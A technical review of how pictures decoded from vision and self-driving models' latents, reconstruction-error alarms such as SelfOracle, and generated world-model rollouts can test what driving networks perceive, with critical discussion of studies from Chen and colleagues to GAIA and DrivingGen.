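The errors are more informative than the averages. When Rathjens and colleagues recoloured a stop sign green, it was still green in the picture rebuilt from DETR's first stage but red in the one rebuilt from the object stage. In another scene, the rebuilt picture left out a row of bollards and showed a man wearing a tie in a suit. When the inverse networks received only each object's box and most likely label, a dark shape resembling a person appeared beside a horse.

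DETR may have discarded the sign's colour, and the inverse networks may have filled in red because most stop signs are red. Consistent with this, a separate test found that recolouring whole images left DETR's detection score unchanged but lowered the Vision Transformer's accuracy. The figure beside the horse is harder to interpret. Rathjens and colleagues suggest that DETR learned which objects tend to occur together, but the inverse networks could have learned this from their own training photographs.

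The missing bollards are more worrying for driving. Rathjens and colleagues suggest that DETR drops objects it does not explicitly recognise, and a car can still hit a bollard that its detector has no label for. When the researchers retrained DETR to preserve information for reconstruction, the pictures improved but detection got worse.

### Many pictures from one set of features

Bordes and colleagues' method draws many diffusion samples from the same features. They applied it mostly to self-supervised networks, which learn from photographs without labels. During training, such a network learns to give similar outputs for cropped or recoloured versions of the same photograph. Researchers had often assumed that its features therefore do not reflect these alterations.

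Bordes and colleagues generated pictures from the 2,048 numbers at the end of the main network, and an animal's pose and size hardly varied from one sample to the next. If they shrank the animal or turned the photograph grey, the samples changed to match. They then decoded from the projector, a small network attached to the end of the main one that engineers use in training and usually discard afterwards. These samples varied much more, and in some networks the background colours no longer matched the photograph. The choice of decoding point can therefore change the impression the pictures give of what the system has learned.

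This method also depends on how accurately the decoder's images reproduce the features it was given. Bordes and colleagues fed their generated samples back into the encoder and ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their features were to those of each sample. For the self-supervised network DINO, the original photograph almost always ranked first, with an average rank of 1.00. For a network trained on labels, the average was 5.65. Some of the variation between that network's samples may therefore come from decoder error rather than from information missing in the features.

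Bordes and colleagues also tested unfamiliar inputs, including street-scene maps from the Cityscapes collection in which each colour marks a type of object. A decoder trained on ordinary photographs reproduced these maps poorly. They then trained a new decoder on the maps, keeping the same frozen encoder, which had never trained on such maps. The new pictures almost matched the originals, so the encoder had captured the street layouts even though the first decoder could not reproduce them.

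### Images that only the network recognises

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used the search method to look for differences between networks and people. They started from noise and adjusted it until its features at a chosen stage of the network nearly matched those of a real photograph, usually without a penalty for looking unnatural. They accepted the result, which they call a model metamer, only if its features matched the photograph's far better than those of random pairs of images match each other, and if the network put it in the same category as the photograph.

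In a network where information flows only forwards, two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage. If a policy receives only the latent, a photograph and its metamer would lead to the same steering.

About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised many metamers from early stages, but their accuracy on those from the last stages of all ten standard vision networks was close to chance, about 6%. Many of these images looked like noise. Self-supervised networks gave similar results. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to cause mistakes, made the metamers easier to recognise, though they were still much harder to recognise than photographs. A penalty for rough images, similar to Mahendran and Vedaldi's, helped less.

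Many images can share a latent, and a decoder trained on street footage will nearly always produce one that looks like a street. An engineer could therefore see a convincing pedestrian without learning that, as these results show, a patch of noise can produce the same latent. A convincing picture is weak evidence that the network identifies pedestrians the way people do. It is uncertain how much this matters on the road, since noise of this kind is unlikely to appear in front of a camera by chance.

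### Sharp pictures from frozen encoders

Decoders have improved greatly since these early experiments. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) froze three widely used encoders and trained a large decoder for each. They call this combination a representation autoencoder. The encoders were DINOv2, which is self-supervised, SigLIP2, which learned from images with text, and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The researchers wanted to generate images, not to inspect encoders. They trained the decoders on much the same mixture of losses as comma.ai's autoencoder.

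Zheng and colleagues' main score, rFID, compares the statistics of the rebuilt images as a group with those of the originals, and lower is better. MAE scored 0.16, DINOv2 0.49 and SigLIP2 0.53. All three beat SD-VAE, a standard autoencoder trained for reconstruction, which scored 0.62. They concluded that even encoders trained to capture meaning keep enough detail for high-quality reconstruction.

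But rFID does not check whether each picture matches its own photograph, and DINOv2 does much worse on that test. *HiRAE* (2026) lists peak signal-to-noise ratios, a measure of pixel accuracy, of 18.8 decibels for the DINOv2 version and 26.9 for SD-VAE, which means the DINOv2 version has about six times the squared error. DINOv2 does worse even though its features contain 196,608 numbers per image, as many as the image itself, while SD-VAE's latent has only 4,096. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) finds the same pattern with a measure of perceptual difference, 0.255 for DINOv2 against 0.14 for SD-VAE and 0.11 for MAE. Both results reflect the tradeoff between realism and accuracy. *DecQ* (2026) reports that pictures from SigLIP2 sometimes kept the impression of text but got its colours wrong, the kind of mistake that matters on a road sign.

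*DINO-Tok* (2025) increased the decoder's size from 125 million to 268 million parameters, with the encoder frozen, to test whether a weak decoder was limiting reconstruction accuracy. Accuracy rose only from 19.44 to 19.56 decibels, so the encoder's features were probably the limit. However, those features came from the end of the encoder, and *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) found that combining the encoder's last several layers recovers much of the fine detail.

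That improvement could be misleading in a generative check. If a driving policy receives only the last layer, a decoder that also uses earlier layers may draw a pedestrian that the last layer no longer encodes.

*Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much the decoder's training can matter. It compares three decoders for the same frozen encoder, DINOv3. One was trained on a fixed combination of seven layers, another on all 23 layers used in the experiment, and the third on randomly chosen subsets. The table gives their accuracy in decibels, where higher is better.

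| Decoder's training input | Tested on seven layers | Tested on all 23 layers | Tested on layer 11 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven fixed layers | 22.6 | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| All 23 layers | 12.5 | 27.0 | 14.3 |
| Random subsets of layers | 23.8 | 27.5 | 25.1 |

When the decoders received only layer 11, the features were identical in all three tests, but accuracy ranged from 14.3 to 25.1 decibels. The two weaker decoders had never trained on that layer by itself, so their results are an extreme case of decoders performing poorly on unfamiliar latents.

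The choice of test images also affects comparisons between encoders. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) rebuilt images from a few extra outputs that DINOv2 and DINOv3 produce alongside those for individual image patches. The test used two photograph collections that the decoders had not trained on. Pictures rebuilt from DINOv3 were more accurate on both, but DINOv2 had the better rFID on one.

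### Encoders in language models and in cars

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, rely on encoders such as SigLIP and SigLIP2. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* compares these two, which share an architecture and differ mainly in their training. SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, predict hidden parts of images and produce consistent features for different views. The researchers trained a decoder for each encoder on 115,000 everyday photographs, and SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes. Reconstructions also improved with larger input images.

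They measured quality by running the original and the reconstruction through a second encoder and comparing the outputs. Using SigLIP2 as one of the two evaluation encoders might have favoured its own reconstructions, but the other encoder, CLIP, gave the same result. The comparison between SigLIP and SigLIP2 is not perfectly controlled, because SigLIP was trained on English text and SigLIP2 on many languages.

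The same work includes a useful check on fill-in. The researchers found a rotation of SigLIP2's features that corresponds to swapping red and blue in an image. When they applied it to the features of new photographs, the decoder produced images with red and blue swapped. These nearly matched the images it produced when the researchers swapped the colours in the photographs themselves. A decoder that filled in colours from what scenes usually look like would not have reproduced the swap.

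Published studies that freeze a car's encoder and rebuild street images from it are hard to find, so most of what researchers know about inversion comes from photographs of animals and everyday objects. *ME³-BEV* (2025) comes close by passing images from six cameras in CARLA, a driving simulator, through a driving system's perception network and decoding the result into an overhead map. The map's road layout, lane markings and static obstacles matched a simulated view from above. This is encouraging for the fixed parts of a scene, but moving ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, are a harder test.

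The best results from photographs may not carry over to driving models. Comma.ai's encoder is limited to about 700 bits, so no decoder could recover as much detail from it as from DINOv2. The detail an encoder keeps also depends on its training. MAE, which learned by filling in missing parts of images, kept the most detail of the three encoders that Zheng and colleagues tested, while AlexNet and DETR discarded much of what their tasks did not require. An encoder trained only to support driving would probably do the same, and whether it kept a half-hidden pedestrian would depend on how often such pedestrians affected the driving in its training data.

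## Rebuilding road scenes from driving models in simulation and on recorded drives

A driving simulator stores the exact position of every car it draws, so researchers can decode an overhead map from a driving model's latent and score it against the true positions without labeling footage by hand. Researchers did much of this work between 2020 and 2023 in the CARLA simulator, which ME³-BEV also used. In several of these systems, the decoder and the policy use the same latent, which makes the systems a closer match for a generative check than networks that classify photographs.

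### Two collisions and an overhead map

*Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Tomizuka, 2020) describes a driving model that receives two images at each step. One comes from a front camera, and the other is an overhead view showing the planned route and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels, and together they contain 24,576 numbers. The encoder combines the images with the previous latent and the car's last action, and outputs a new latent of 288 numbers.

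Two decoders rebuild the camera and lidar images from this latent. Another decoder draws an overhead map, also 64 by 64 pixels, which shows the drivable road, lane markings and route, with other vehicles as green boxes and the car itself as a red one. The policy takes the same 288 numbers and outputs the driving commands.

Everything trains together. Slightly simplified, the training procedure maximises

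E[Σ log p(xₜ | zₜ) + Σ log p(mₜ | zₜ) − D] + E[Σ (rₜ − log π(aₜ | zₜ))]

The first bracket rewards a latent z from which the decoders can rebuild the sensor images x and the true map m. D penalises latents that the model could not have predicted from the previous latent and action. The second bracket trains the policy π by trial and error. The reward r grows with the car's speed and falls by 200 for a collision and by 10 for each step above 8 metres per second. The term −log π encourages the policy to try varied actions a. The model needs the true map only for training. When it drives, it receives only sensor images, and the decoder produces the map from the latent.

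To measure errors in the map, Chen and colleagues averaged the difference between the decoded map m̂ and the true one over every colour value of every pixel:

e = (1/N) Σ sum(|m̂ᵢ − mᵢ|) / (W × H × C)

W and H are the map's width and height, C is the number of colour values per pixel, and colours run from 0 to 1. Over N = 10,000 simulated frames, e was 0.032, which the paper describes as high accuracy.

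That average could hide serious errors. Suppose another vehicle's box covers 32 pixels, and leaving it out changes the colour values at each of those pixels by a total of 1. The omission adds 32/12,288, or about 0.0026, to the frame's error. If a decoder left out one such vehicle in every frame, the average would rise by only about 8%. A count of missed and invented vehicles would have been much more useful for judging safety.

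The road layout in the maps is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Chen and colleagues tested the model in the same virtual town where it had trained. The town has about 6 kilometres of road, so the decoder could have stored the layout in its weights and drawn the lanes from the car's location alone. Chen and colleagues point out that one decoded map correctly placed the car at an intersection, although nothing in the sensor images directly indicated one. The latent may have carried this over from earlier frames, but the decoder could also have used a stored layout. The same doubt doesn't apply to the green boxes, because the simulator placed the 100 other vehicles at random for each run.

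The most interesting decoded maps come from two collisions. In one, the car hit a vehicle at an intersection, and the map did not show that vehicle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sensor images were too coarse, since even a person can hardly see the vehicle in the camera image. In the other, a vehicle was partly in the car's lane, but the map placed it entirely within its own lane. They suggest this happened because almost every vehicle in the training data had kept to its lane.

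Both explanations are plausible, and the second shows how hard it is to locate a fault. A decoder that has nearly always drawn vehicles inside their lanes may draw one there even when the latent encodes its position correctly. The crash is some evidence against this, because the car drove as if its lane were clear. But it could also have crashed because the policy had little practice with vehicles in that position. It would have helped to feed the policy a latent from a scene where the vehicle really was in its own lane and compare the commands.

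Two chosen examples also can't show how often the method works. To estimate that, an engineer would need to know how many of the collisions came with a wrong map and how often the map was just as wrong when the car drove on safely.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework shows how the model represents its surroundings but "does not provide any intuition about how it makes the decisions". If the map had shown the encroaching vehicle in the right place, the collision would have remained unexplained.

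### Other models that decode maps, objects and images

In *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving*, Hu, Corrado and colleagues (2022) tested their model, MILE, in a town it had never trained on, so its weights could not contain the layout. MILE learned from 32 hours of recorded driving in four other CARLA towns by imitating an expert, which was a separate driving program. It encodes a high-resolution front-camera image, a small route map and the car's speed. Its state consists of a 1,024-number history and a 512-number description of the present, and both the policy and the map decoder receive the full state.

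The decoded map covers a square about 38 metres across and distinguishes vehicles, pedestrians, road, lane markings and the colour of traffic lights. The design also allows for a decoder that rebuilds camera images, but Hu and colleagues set the weight of that task to zero for simplicity, so MILE produces only maps.

MILE achieved a driving score of 61.1, compared with 46.5 for the best earlier method tested and 88.4 for the expert. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each collision or traffic offence, so it does not directly measure the quality of the maps. The example maps look sensible, but Hu and colleagues do not use any of them to diagnose a misperception.

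A separate experiment supports Chen and colleagues' suspicion about coarse images. When Hu and colleagues trained MILE on images of 75 by 120 pixels instead of 600 by 960, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.24 to 0.77 per kilometre, collisions with pedestrians from 0.01 to 0.07, and red-light violations from 0.13 to 3.07. An encoder cannot capture detail that is missing from the image, and Chen and colleagues' camera image was even coarser.

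MILE's driving policy depends on the model's memory. When Hu and colleagues added random noise to the past state while the car was driving, the score dropped from 62.1 to 48.8. A map decoded from that memory therefore draws on information that matters to the driving. However, the noise disturbed everything in the memory at once, so this test can't show whether a particular pedestrian mattered.

Second, larger latents made the driving worse. Hu and colleagues tried latents with up to about 160,000 numbers, a typical size for networks that generate dense images, but the model drove best with 512. They suspect that a large latent is harder to train because the model also has to learn to predict it. This somewhat weakens generated pictures as a check, since a decoder may have to fill in more when it works from the latent that is best for driving.

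The decoder also has 34.2 million weights, compared with the policy's 5.9 million, so it may pick up traces that the policy cannot use.

In *Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) decoded a wider range of facts. Their model combines a front-camera image with three lidar frames into one feature of 65,536 numbers. Separate branches decode other road users and their next movements, a map of the road, traffic lights and stop signs, and the weather. The planner uses the same feature to output four points for the car to steer towards.

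Each branch first multiplies the shared latent feature's 1,024 channels by its own learned weights, so the branches emphasise different parts of it. Sun and colleagues compared these weights using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern of emphasis. The planner's weights had a similarity of 0.65 with those for other road users, 0.62 with the road map, 0.33 with the weather and 0.22 with traffic rules. The traffic-rule task still affected the driving. When the researchers trained a version without it, their measure of red-light offences doubled, from 0.08 to 0.16. Similar emphasis is evidently a poor guide to how much a task influences the car, so the low score for traffic rules doesn't show that a correctly decoded traffic light reveals little about the driving.

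On a set of 42 CARLA routes, the full model scored 86.8. Sun and colleagues show only successful pictures from it, so their work does not show what a picture would look like when the model misperceives a scene. They also compare it with InterFuser, a driving model that can pass its readable outputs to a hand-written safety controller. InterFuser scored 91.8 with that controller and 79.5 with an ordinary one. Readable outputs can evidently improve driving when the car acts on them, but pictures made for engineers have no effect until someone looks at them.

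The model with the smallest latent doesn't drive. In *On the Road with 16 Neurons* (Plebe and Da Lio, 2020), an encoder compresses a synthetic street image to 128 numbers, reserving 16 for cars and another 16 for lane markings. One decoder rebuilds the whole image from all 128 numbers, while the car and lane decoders each receive only their own 16. This makes their pictures easier to interpret, because if the car decoder draws a car in an unusual position, that position must have come through the 16 car numbers.

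Plebe and Da Lio scored these pictures by overlap, the area the decoded and true shapes share divided by the area they cover together. Their best version, which also learned to predict the next frame, scored 0.80 for cars and 0.71 for lanes. Those scores cover the entire dataset, including the 70% used for training, so they probably overstate how well the model would do on new streets. The model has no category for pedestrians or cyclists.

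They also compared the same scene in four kinds of light. The car and lane numbers hardly changed in the version that learned to predict frames, as they should when only the light differs. They changed considerably in the version without prediction, even though its overlap score for cars was only slightly lower, at 0.77. A decoder can thus draw similar pictures from quite different latents, so the pictures alone would not show how unstable the encoding was.

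Plebe and Da Lio also blended the latents of two different frames in varying proportions and decoded the blends, producing a series of plausible streets that had never existed. They present this as a success, which it is for a model meant to imagine scenes. For a generative check, however, it is a warning about fill-in, because a plausible decoded street does not prove that the latent came from a sensible reading of a real one.

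| Model | What the decoders produce | Does a policy use the same latent? | Driving score | Misperceptions shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Camera image, lidar image, overhead map | Yes | Reported as reward, not comparable | One missed vehicle, one misplaced |
| Hu and colleagues (MILE) | Overhead map | Yes | 61.1, in an unfamiliar town | None |
| Sun and colleagues | Road users, road map, traffic rules, weather | Yes, with its own channel weights | 86.8, on 42 routes | None |
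| Plebe and Da Lio | Camera image, cars, lanes | No policy | None | None |

The two driving scores come from different routes and conditions, so they do not rank the models.

### How training a decoder can change the latent

An engineer who adds a decoder to a finished driving model leaves the encoder unchanged. In the driving systems above, the map decoder and the rest of the model learned at the same time, and this changes what the picture can prove. With z for the latent, π for the policy and D for the map decoder, joint training minimises

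L = L_drive(π(z)) + λ L_map(D(z))

where L_drive measures driving errors, L_map measures map errors, and λ sets how much the map counts. The signal that reaches the encoder is

∂L/∂z = ∂L_drive/∂z + λ ∂L_map/∂z

The second term trains the encoder to keep any information that improves the map, whether or not it helps the driving. In MILE, the main map term had a weight of 0.1 and the driving term had a weight of 1. If the encoder is frozen, neither term can change the latent.

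A simple latent might hold just two numbers, one for the length of clear road ahead and one for whether somebody is standing at the kerb beside a parked van. If people at the kerb almost never affected the driving in the training data, the policy may learn to give the second number no weight. Training on driving alone would then not teach the encoder to produce that number, and a decoder added afterwards would draw an empty kerb. Training the encoder and decoder jointly would teach it to, because the true map contains a pedestrian. The decoded map would then be correct, but the car would still not slow down because the policy gives that number no weight.

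The jointly trained map accurately shows the driving model's latent. But it can't show what the model would have learned from driving alone, and it may make engineers too confident that the policy responds to everything it shows.

The change also often seems to improve the driving. With a single lidar frame, Sun and colleagues' model scored 59.3 without the four decoding tasks and 84.7 with them. When they removed only the task of detecting and predicting other road users from the full model, their measure of collisions with vehicles rose from 0.56 to 1.06, and with pedestrians from 0.10 to 0.18. Most likely, the tasks put information about road users into the latent and the policy learned to use it.

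MILE's results suggest the same, but less clearly. Its score was 61.1 with the map task and 55.0 without it, but each figure is an average of three runs with a spread of just over 3 points, so the gap might be partly chance. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a version with no map still drove far better than the standard methods they compared it with, so a readable map isn't essential for driving to improve.

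An engineer could measure how the map task affects the latent by training two copies of a driving model, one with the task and one without. The next step would be to freeze both encoders, train a new decoder for each, and compare the maps. If pedestrians appear only in maps from the copy trained with the map task, that task caused the latent to encode them. Hu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues trained such pairs but used them to compare driving. An option that needs less computation is to train the decoder alongside the policy while blocking its signal to the encoder, which sets the second term above to zero. The latent then develops as it would have without the decoder, but the map would probably be worse, and the driving might be too.

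### Reconstruction error as an alarm

A person has to inspect the pictures described so far. A computer can also compare a reconstruction with the camera image, reduce the difference to one number, and sound an alarm when that number is too high. This assumes that an autoencoder rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly.

An early system by Amini and colleagues, at MIT and Toyota, both rebuilt camera images and steered. As Plebe and Da Lio describe it, the system used a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution for each number in its latent. The autoencoder compressed a camera image to 25 numbers and rebuilt the image from them, and the system used one of the 25 as the steering angle. Amini and colleagues also used the system to flag input unlike the training data, a task called novelty detection.

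This ties the picture to the driving more closely than a separate autoencoder would, because both come from the same encoder. But the other 24 numbers do not feed into the steering, so they could fully encode a pedestrian who has no effect on the steering number.

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) used a fully separate autoencoder for their alarm, SelfOracle. They trained the autoencoder on images from normal driving in Udacity's simulator. While the car drives, SelfOracle rebuilds each camera image and averages the squared difference from the original over all pixels. It then averages this error over several recent frames so that one odd frame doesn't trigger the alarm.

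To choose a threshold, they fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. If F is the cumulative distribution, giving the share of normal errors below any value, and ε is the rate of false alarms that the engineer will accept, the threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

In one example, the fitted curve has shape 15 and rate 392. This gives an average error of about 0.038 and a threshold of about 0.056 for ε = 5% and 0.065 for ε = 1%.

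The test used three driving networks trained to steer by imitating a person. Each drove two laps on each of three tracks in normal conditions and in seven altered ones, which mixed rain, snow, fog and a cycle of day and night. A drive counted as a failure when the car hit something or left the road. The alarm counted as catching a failure only if it sounded within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The table covers 526 failures and includes the researchers' own version of DeepRoad, a rival method that compares features of the camera image with those of training images.

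| Method and accepted false-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms in altered conditions | False alarms in normal conditions | Alarms in altered conditions that preceded a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, 5% | 405 (77%) | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28% |
| Variational autoencoder, 1% | 294 (56%) | 5.2% | 0.2% | 32% |
| Simple autoencoder, 5% | 381 (72%) | 10.6% | 5.2% | 30% |
| Simple autoencoder, 1% | 314 (60%) | 5.3% | 0.2% | 34% |
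| DeepRoad, 5% | 172 (33%) | 9.7% | 5.4% | 12% |
| DeepRoad, 1% | 110 (21%) | 6.3% | 4.0% | 11% |

The false-alarm rates are shares of three-second windows in which no failure was coming. A rate of 4.6% in normal conditions therefore means very roughly one false alarm a minute, which few drivers would tolerate. At 0.2% it is more like one every 25 minutes, but SelfOracle then misses more than 40% of the failures. (The paper's introduction pairs the 77% catch rate with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its detailed results give 4.6% for that setting.)

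SelfOracle could warn up to about six seconds ahead, and its performance hardly declined as the required warning time grew. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about this result because they had made the weather and light worsen gradually, so the images were already becoming unusual well before the car left the road. There would be no such gradual change if a child ran out from behind a van.

### Unfamiliar scenes and missed objects

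SelfOracle's autoencoder receives the camera image and nothing from the driving network. If two cars with different driving networks reach the same spot in the same rain, SelfOracle gives both the same score, even if only one stays on the road. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) makes this its main criticism. The autoencoder's only link to the driving network is that both trained on the same images, so scenes that are easy for one are likely to be easy for the other.

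Stocco and colleagues' figures show how weak that link can be. With the variational autoencoder at the 5% setting, the three driving networks failed 196, 209 and 121 times in altered conditions, and SelfOracle raised 453, 489 and 490 alarms. The network with by far the fewest failures got the most alarms, and only 20% of them preceded a failure, compared with about a third for the other two. The totals are approximate because the counting rules leave out some repeated false alarms, but this is the pattern to expect from an alarm that responds to the weather and not to how well a particular network drives in it.

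A missed pedestrian would be even harder to catch. Suppose the visible parts of the pedestrian fill a thousandth of the frame, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even if the autoencoder got all those pixels completely wrong, the average error would rise by at most 0.001. In the fitted example above, the 5% threshold is about 0.018 above the average for normal driving, far more than the pedestrian could add. Rain can easily add that much because it covers the whole image.

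A low error doesn't prove that a scene is familiar either. An autoencoder trained on footage without dense fog may still rebuild a nearly uniform grey image of fog quite accurately, because the image has so little detail to get wrong.

Replacing the error with a probability does not remove the problem, because a generative model can assign a high probability to an unfamiliar image. Suppose a model describes each frame by n independent numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable frame has a zero in every place and would look like a bland average of all streets. Real frames are typically about √n away from that point, so with 10,000 numbers almost every real frame is about 100 units away. The model therefore assigns a higher probability to the bland average than to any street the camera has recorded.

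ThirdEye, a later alarm, uses the driving network's own attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence the network. Its score is either the average value of the map's pixels or the error of an autoencoder that rebuilds the map. Two driving networks can therefore at least receive different scores for the same frame. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* describes the approach as promising, but treats the scores as only a stand-in for the network's true uncertainty. An unusual attention map may show that the network is processing a scene unusually, but it doesn't identify what the network missed.

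A better alarm would rebuild the sensor images from the driving model's own latent and compare them with the real ones, object by object. Chen and colleagues' model already has most of the parts. On a real road, the car has no true overhead map for comparison, but it does have a real lidar image. If the lidar records something solid in the car's lane and the lidar image decoded from the latent shows clear road, the car could detect the mismatch without human labels. Engineers would still have to measure how often the decoder omits objects that the latent contains, because each omission would cause a false alarm.

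## Generated futures as a test of what a world model has learned

Comparing a decoded picture with the camera or lidar image can expose errors about the present, but it can't show whether a model has learned that a pedestrian still exists while a lorry hides them, or that drivers usually brake when another car cuts in. A world model needs this kind of knowledge to predict how a scene will develop, so engineers can look for it in rollouts. They give the model the same opening frames several times, change what the car does next, and compare the futures it generates.

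### One opening, several actions

A rollout is a sample from

p(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | x₁, …, xₜ, a)

where x₁ to xₜ are the real opening frames and a is the car's planned path. On the street with the parked van, an engineer might generate one set of rollouts in which the car brakes, another in which it carries on at 30 km/h, and a third in which it swings out across the centre line.

Objects should persist in every rollout. The van can leave the frame as the car passes it, but it shouldn't vanish in plain view. The pedestrian is harder to judge, because someone who disappears behind a van may have walked away. The pedestrian's absence from a single rollout is therefore weak evidence of a flaw, but absence from nearly all of them suggests that the world model doesn't keep track of hidden objects.

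The geometry should also hold, and engineers can calculate what it should be. In a simple camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears x = fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. After the car drives d metres straight ahead, the point should appear at

x′ = fX / (Z − d)

With f = 1,000, a corner of the van 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead starts at 100 pixels, and a lamp post 2 metres to the right and 40 metres ahead starts at 50. After the car drives 10 metres forward, they should be at 200 and 67. If the rollout puts them at 150 and 60, both positions match a car that has driven only 6.7 metres, so the street has kept its shape but the world model has applied only part of the action. If the rollout puts them at 150 and 67, no single forward movement fits both, so the street has changed shape.

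Testing reactions takes many rollouts because the starting noise also changes what the traffic does. The engineer can count how often the car behind brakes with and without a cut-in. If it brakes in 60 of 100 rollouts with the cut-in and in 15 of 100 without it (invented figures), the cut-in accounts for the difference of 45 percentage points. If it brakes in 15 of 100 either way, the world model is generating typical traffic that does not react to the self-driving car.

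A recording exists only for the path the human driver took, so nobody knows what the driver behind would have done if the car had taken another path. An engineer can identify impossible events in rollouts of other paths and judge whether the rest is plausible, but can't mark each frame right or wrong.

Extra inputs can invalidate this test, as they can a test based on decoded pictures. If a simulator receives the future positions of all the other vehicles, sensible traffic in its rollouts is not evidence of what the network has learned.

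### From comma.ai's first simulator to GAIA-4

Santana and Hotz (2016) described an early learned driving simulator from comma.ai in *Learning a Driving Simulator*. An autoencoder compressed each road image into a latent, and a second network predicted the next latent from the previous ones and the car's controls. They trained the second network only on latents, but the decoded video still looked like a road for many frames. The training footage was mostly motorway driving, which changes little from one second to the next, so a stable road in the generated video was weak evidence that the model had learned about traffic.

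Wayve, a British company that develops driving software, introduced a much larger world model called GAIA-1 in 2023. It turns video, text and actions into a sequence of discrete symbols and learns to predict the next one, as a language model does. In *A Generative World Model for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Russell and colleagues list three abilities that emerged from this training: generalising to situations outside the training data, awareness of context, and an understanding of 3D geometry. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, also praised how other road users in the videos reacted to the car.

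These inferences are based on how the videos look, and some are more secure than others. Engineers can check the geometry with the formula above. Generalisation is harder to establish, because a plausible video of an unusual manoeuvre can still show the wrong consequences.

*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor with 8.4 billion parameters, which Wayve trained on about 25 million two-second clips from the UK, the US and Germany. An encoder compresses 24 frames from one camera into 80,640 numbers, called latents, a 384-fold reduction. The world model then predicts further latents for up to five cameras at once. The action consists of the car's speed and the curvature of its path. For long rollouts, the model repeatedly adds its own predictions to the context, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Wayve evaluated the model on whole areas excluded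 from training, so that it could not score well by remembering a street.

GAIA-2 can also take the positions of other road users, the weather, the number of lanes and the state of the traffic lights as inputs. This makes it a better simulator, but an engineer who wants to test what it has learned has to leave these inputs out. During training, Russell and colleagues randomly withheld each of them 80% of the time, so the model can work without them.

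GAIA-2 can optionally generate a scene from a "scenario embedding", a latent from a separate Wayve network trained to encode information relevant to driving, such as the road layout and the arrangement of other vehicles. GAIA-2 then acts as a decoder for that network's latent, so the generated scenes could help check what the network has learned. Russell and colleagues present the embedding as a way to control the generated scene, not as a check on the other network. A decoder with billions of parameters would also fill in a lot of detail that the latent doesn't contain, so such a check would need the no-latent and swapped-latent controls.

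GAIA-3 followed in December 2025. It has 15 billion parameters and ten times as much pre-training data as GAIA-2, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) describes how GAIA-3 can replay a real drive with the car's path changed and everything else in the scene kept consistent. This suits tests of geometry, but it can test reactions only if the other vehicles are free to depart from the recording. GAIA-4, from August 2026, can let some vehicles respond to the car while the rest of the scene follows the recorded drive.

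### Fourteen models on the same 400 scenes

Companies choose which videos to publish, so testing models on the same scenes is more informative than looking at published videos. *DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on the same 400 scenes. Half came from the internet and covered regions and weather that driving datasets neglect, including sandstorms, floods and snow at night. The other half came from five driving datasets and included the path the car actually took. Each model generated 100 frames from one front-camera image.

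Seven of the models were general video generators, two were for robotics and other physical tasks, and five were for driving. The researchers measured how closely the videos as a group resembled real ones, how good each looked, whether the scene stayed consistent, and how far the car strayed from the given path. To recover the car's path, they tracked fixed points from frame to frame and estimated their distances. They also tracked road users. When one vanished, they showed a vision-language model the first and last frames in which it was visible and the first frame after it vanished, and the model judged whether the disappearance was natural.

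The table gives results for eight of the models on the half with known paths. Visual quality and quality of motion are scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Quality of motion is higher for a smooth ride and lower for zigzags and cars that barely move.

| Model | Type | Visual quality | Videos without unnatural disappearances | Quality of the car's motion | Average distance from the given path |
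|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.1 | General, commercial | 0.55 | 97% | 0.69 | 30.0 m |
| Gen-3 Alpha Turbo | General, commercial | 0.57 | 95% | 0.68 | 33.4 m |
| Wan2.2 | General, open | 0.51 | 90% | 0.64 | 27.4 m |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | Physical tasks | 0.48 | 90% | 0.64 | 22.4 m |
| Vista | Driving | 0.41 | 87% | 0.60 | 19.7 m |
| UniFuture | Driving | 0.40 | 88% | 0.54 | 20.2 m |
| GEM | Driving | 0.45 | 75% | 0.51 | 25.7 m |
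| VaViM | Driving | 0.49 | 97% | 0.19 | 41.9 m |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general models' videos look better but break physics, while driving models' videos show realistic motion but look worse. The figures support the first half of each claim better than the second. Vista and UniFuture followed the given path most closely. But the two commercial general models scored higher than every driving model for the quality of the car's motion, and fewer road users vanished from their videos than from most of the driving models' videos. General video generators normally take an image and a text description as input, so they probably had no exact path to follow, and their large path errors may be due more to this than to a failure to model physics.

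Even the lowest path error was almost 20 metres, enough to put a car on the wrong side of a junction. Some of that error may come from the measurement, because blurred or repeated textures make it harder to recover the car's path from the video.

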